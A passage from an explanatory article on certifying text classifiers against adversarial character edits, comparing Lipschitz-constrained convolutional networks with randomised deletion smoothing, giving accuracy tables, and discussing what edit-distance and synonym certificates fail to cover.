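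If a network represents "a" as (0.6, 0) and "b" as (0, 0.8), inserting or deleting either letter changes the embedded text by at most 0.8, and replacing one with the other changes it by 1.0.

| Part of the network | Factor | Largest effect of one edit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Character vectors | – | 1.0 |
| Convolution over two characters, with matrix norms 0.5 and 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ReLU, then a sum over all positions | 1 | 1.2 |
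| Distance between the weight vectors of the two classes | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The convolution's factor is a sum because every character falls into two windows, once as the first character and once as the second. Each edit can reduce the logit gap by at most 1.8, so a text with a gap of 4.0 has 4.0 / 1.8 = 2.2 certified edits, rounded down to 2. Two edits leave a gap of at least 0.4, but a third could bring it to −1.4. With more than two classes, the number of certified edits is the smallest result across all rival classes.

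During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant. One edit then changes the gap by at most 1, so a text needs a gap of at least k to withstand k edits. Unlike growth bounds, this method also covers the last layer, so scaling up that layer gives no advantage.

### Certified accuracy at one and two edits

The tested networks are small, with one convolutional layer of 100 filters, and read text as single lowercase characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three variants for each task, each using a different norm to measure vector length. The table shows the variant with the highest certified accuracy at one edit, alongside its accuracy under Charmer, an attack that edits characters.

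| Task | Clean accuracy | One edit: after attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: after attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-news articles | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

For one edit, brute force gives the exact answer by classifying every possible version of an item. An AG News item has up to 85,686 such versions, and checking them all shows that 62.1% of the items are robust. The attack therefore found nearly all the vulnerable items, but the Lipschitz certificate failed to certify more than a third of the robust ones. The certificate is much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per item compared with 29 seconds for brute force. Interval bounds certified 61.5% of IMDB reviews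 at one edit, twice as many as the Lipschitz certificate, but they took slightly longer than brute force and so are of no use here. At two edits, brute force is too slow, and only the Lipschitz certificate gave any result.

Fake-news articles did far better than the other texts, although those figures come from only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, the same variant certified 88.9% at one edit, 76.0% at two and 4.3% at ten. Length probably explains much of the difference between fake-news articles and the other texts. The network adds up evidence over all positions, so a long article can produce a wide gap, while a single edit changes that gap by at most 1. The certified items in AG News were also longer on average, at 259 characters compared with 228 for the rest.

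The guarantee comes with a large drop in clean accuracy. On SST-2, adding the constraint to the same network lowered validation accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6% and raised the share of certified texts from zero to 7.2%. BERT classifies about 95% of AG News items correctly, 20 points more than the best certified network. Adding layers, which would normally help, lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

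Penalising the Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it at 1 worked badly. A mild penalty left certified accuracy near zero, and a strong one produced a network that gave nearly every review the same label. That network had the highest certified accuracy in the experiment, 55.7% on SST-2, but its clean accuracy was only 56.2% and it was useless as a classifier. Certified accuracy therefore has to be read together with clean accuracy.

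### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier using only its outputs. It classifies many noisy copies of a text and takes a vote. The version for edits makes each copy by deleting tokens at random. If the deletions remove every token that the attacker replaced, the altered text and the original yield the same copy. With a deletion rate of 0.9, this happens with probability 0.9ʳ for r replacements, so the share of votes for any class can change by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same limit for edits in general. If one of two classes has 70% of the votes, two edits can lower its share to 51% and three can lower it to 43%, so the certificate covers two edits.

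The method works with any architecture, including full pretrained transformers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) applied it to RoBERTa and raised the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and remain recognisable. The average number of certified edits was more than 50% higher than with earlier smoothing methods, and clean accuracy was at most 2 points lower. But each prediction takes 1,000 runs of the classifier and each certificate another 4,000, whereas the Lipschitz certificate takes one run. The vote shares are also estimates, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The developer sets that chance in advance.

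Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried deletion smoothing on their own networks, removing 90% of the characters. On AG News, clean accuracy dropped to 48.2% and only 4.6% of items were certified at one edit. On SST-2, however, smoothing certified slightly more reviews than their own method. This is a hard test for smoothing, because the networks had been trained on complete texts. Huang and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa for deletion smoothing, consider the convolutional networks' guarantees much weaker than those from smoothing.

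Other forms of smoothing certify different things. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to large language models and counts only replaced tokens, not insertions or deletions. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add noise to the hidden layers of BERT and RoBERTa and mask words that strongly affect the loss. Their BERT classifier kept 56.4% accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack. However, the paper's theorem gives its guarantee as a distance between vectors, so a developer cannot use it to work out which word swaps are safe.

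### What lies outside the guarantee

None of the certificates computed from the weights covers a full pretrained transformer. Attention is one obstacle, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant for unrestricted inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also name the tokeniser, which can turn one typo into several changed tokens. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokeniser but classify texts poorly. Brau and colleagues call the work on character edits a first step for Lipschitz certificates in language.

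A synonym certificate doesn't cover words that are not on the list. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified methods assume knowledge of the attacker's synonyms, but their own regions depend on eight GloVe neighbours per word. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet and the particle-swarm attack takes them from HowNet, so either can leave the region. Inserting or deleting a word also leaves the region, because the inequality compares texts of equal length.

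Edit-distance certificates need no such list, but they cover only a few edits. A certificate for two character edits covers a typo or two but not the swap of "superb" for "terrific", and TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical AG News item. A paraphrase that rewrites a sentence is far beyond both kinds of limit, even when its meaning is identical.

The limits also include texts they should exclude. Deleting two letters turns "I was unhappy with the service" into "I was happy with the service". A classifier certified for two edits around the first review must also label the second one negative, which is wrong. Synonym regions have the same weakness when a word's nearest neighbours include its opposite. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning, and a tighter bound would not fix this problem.
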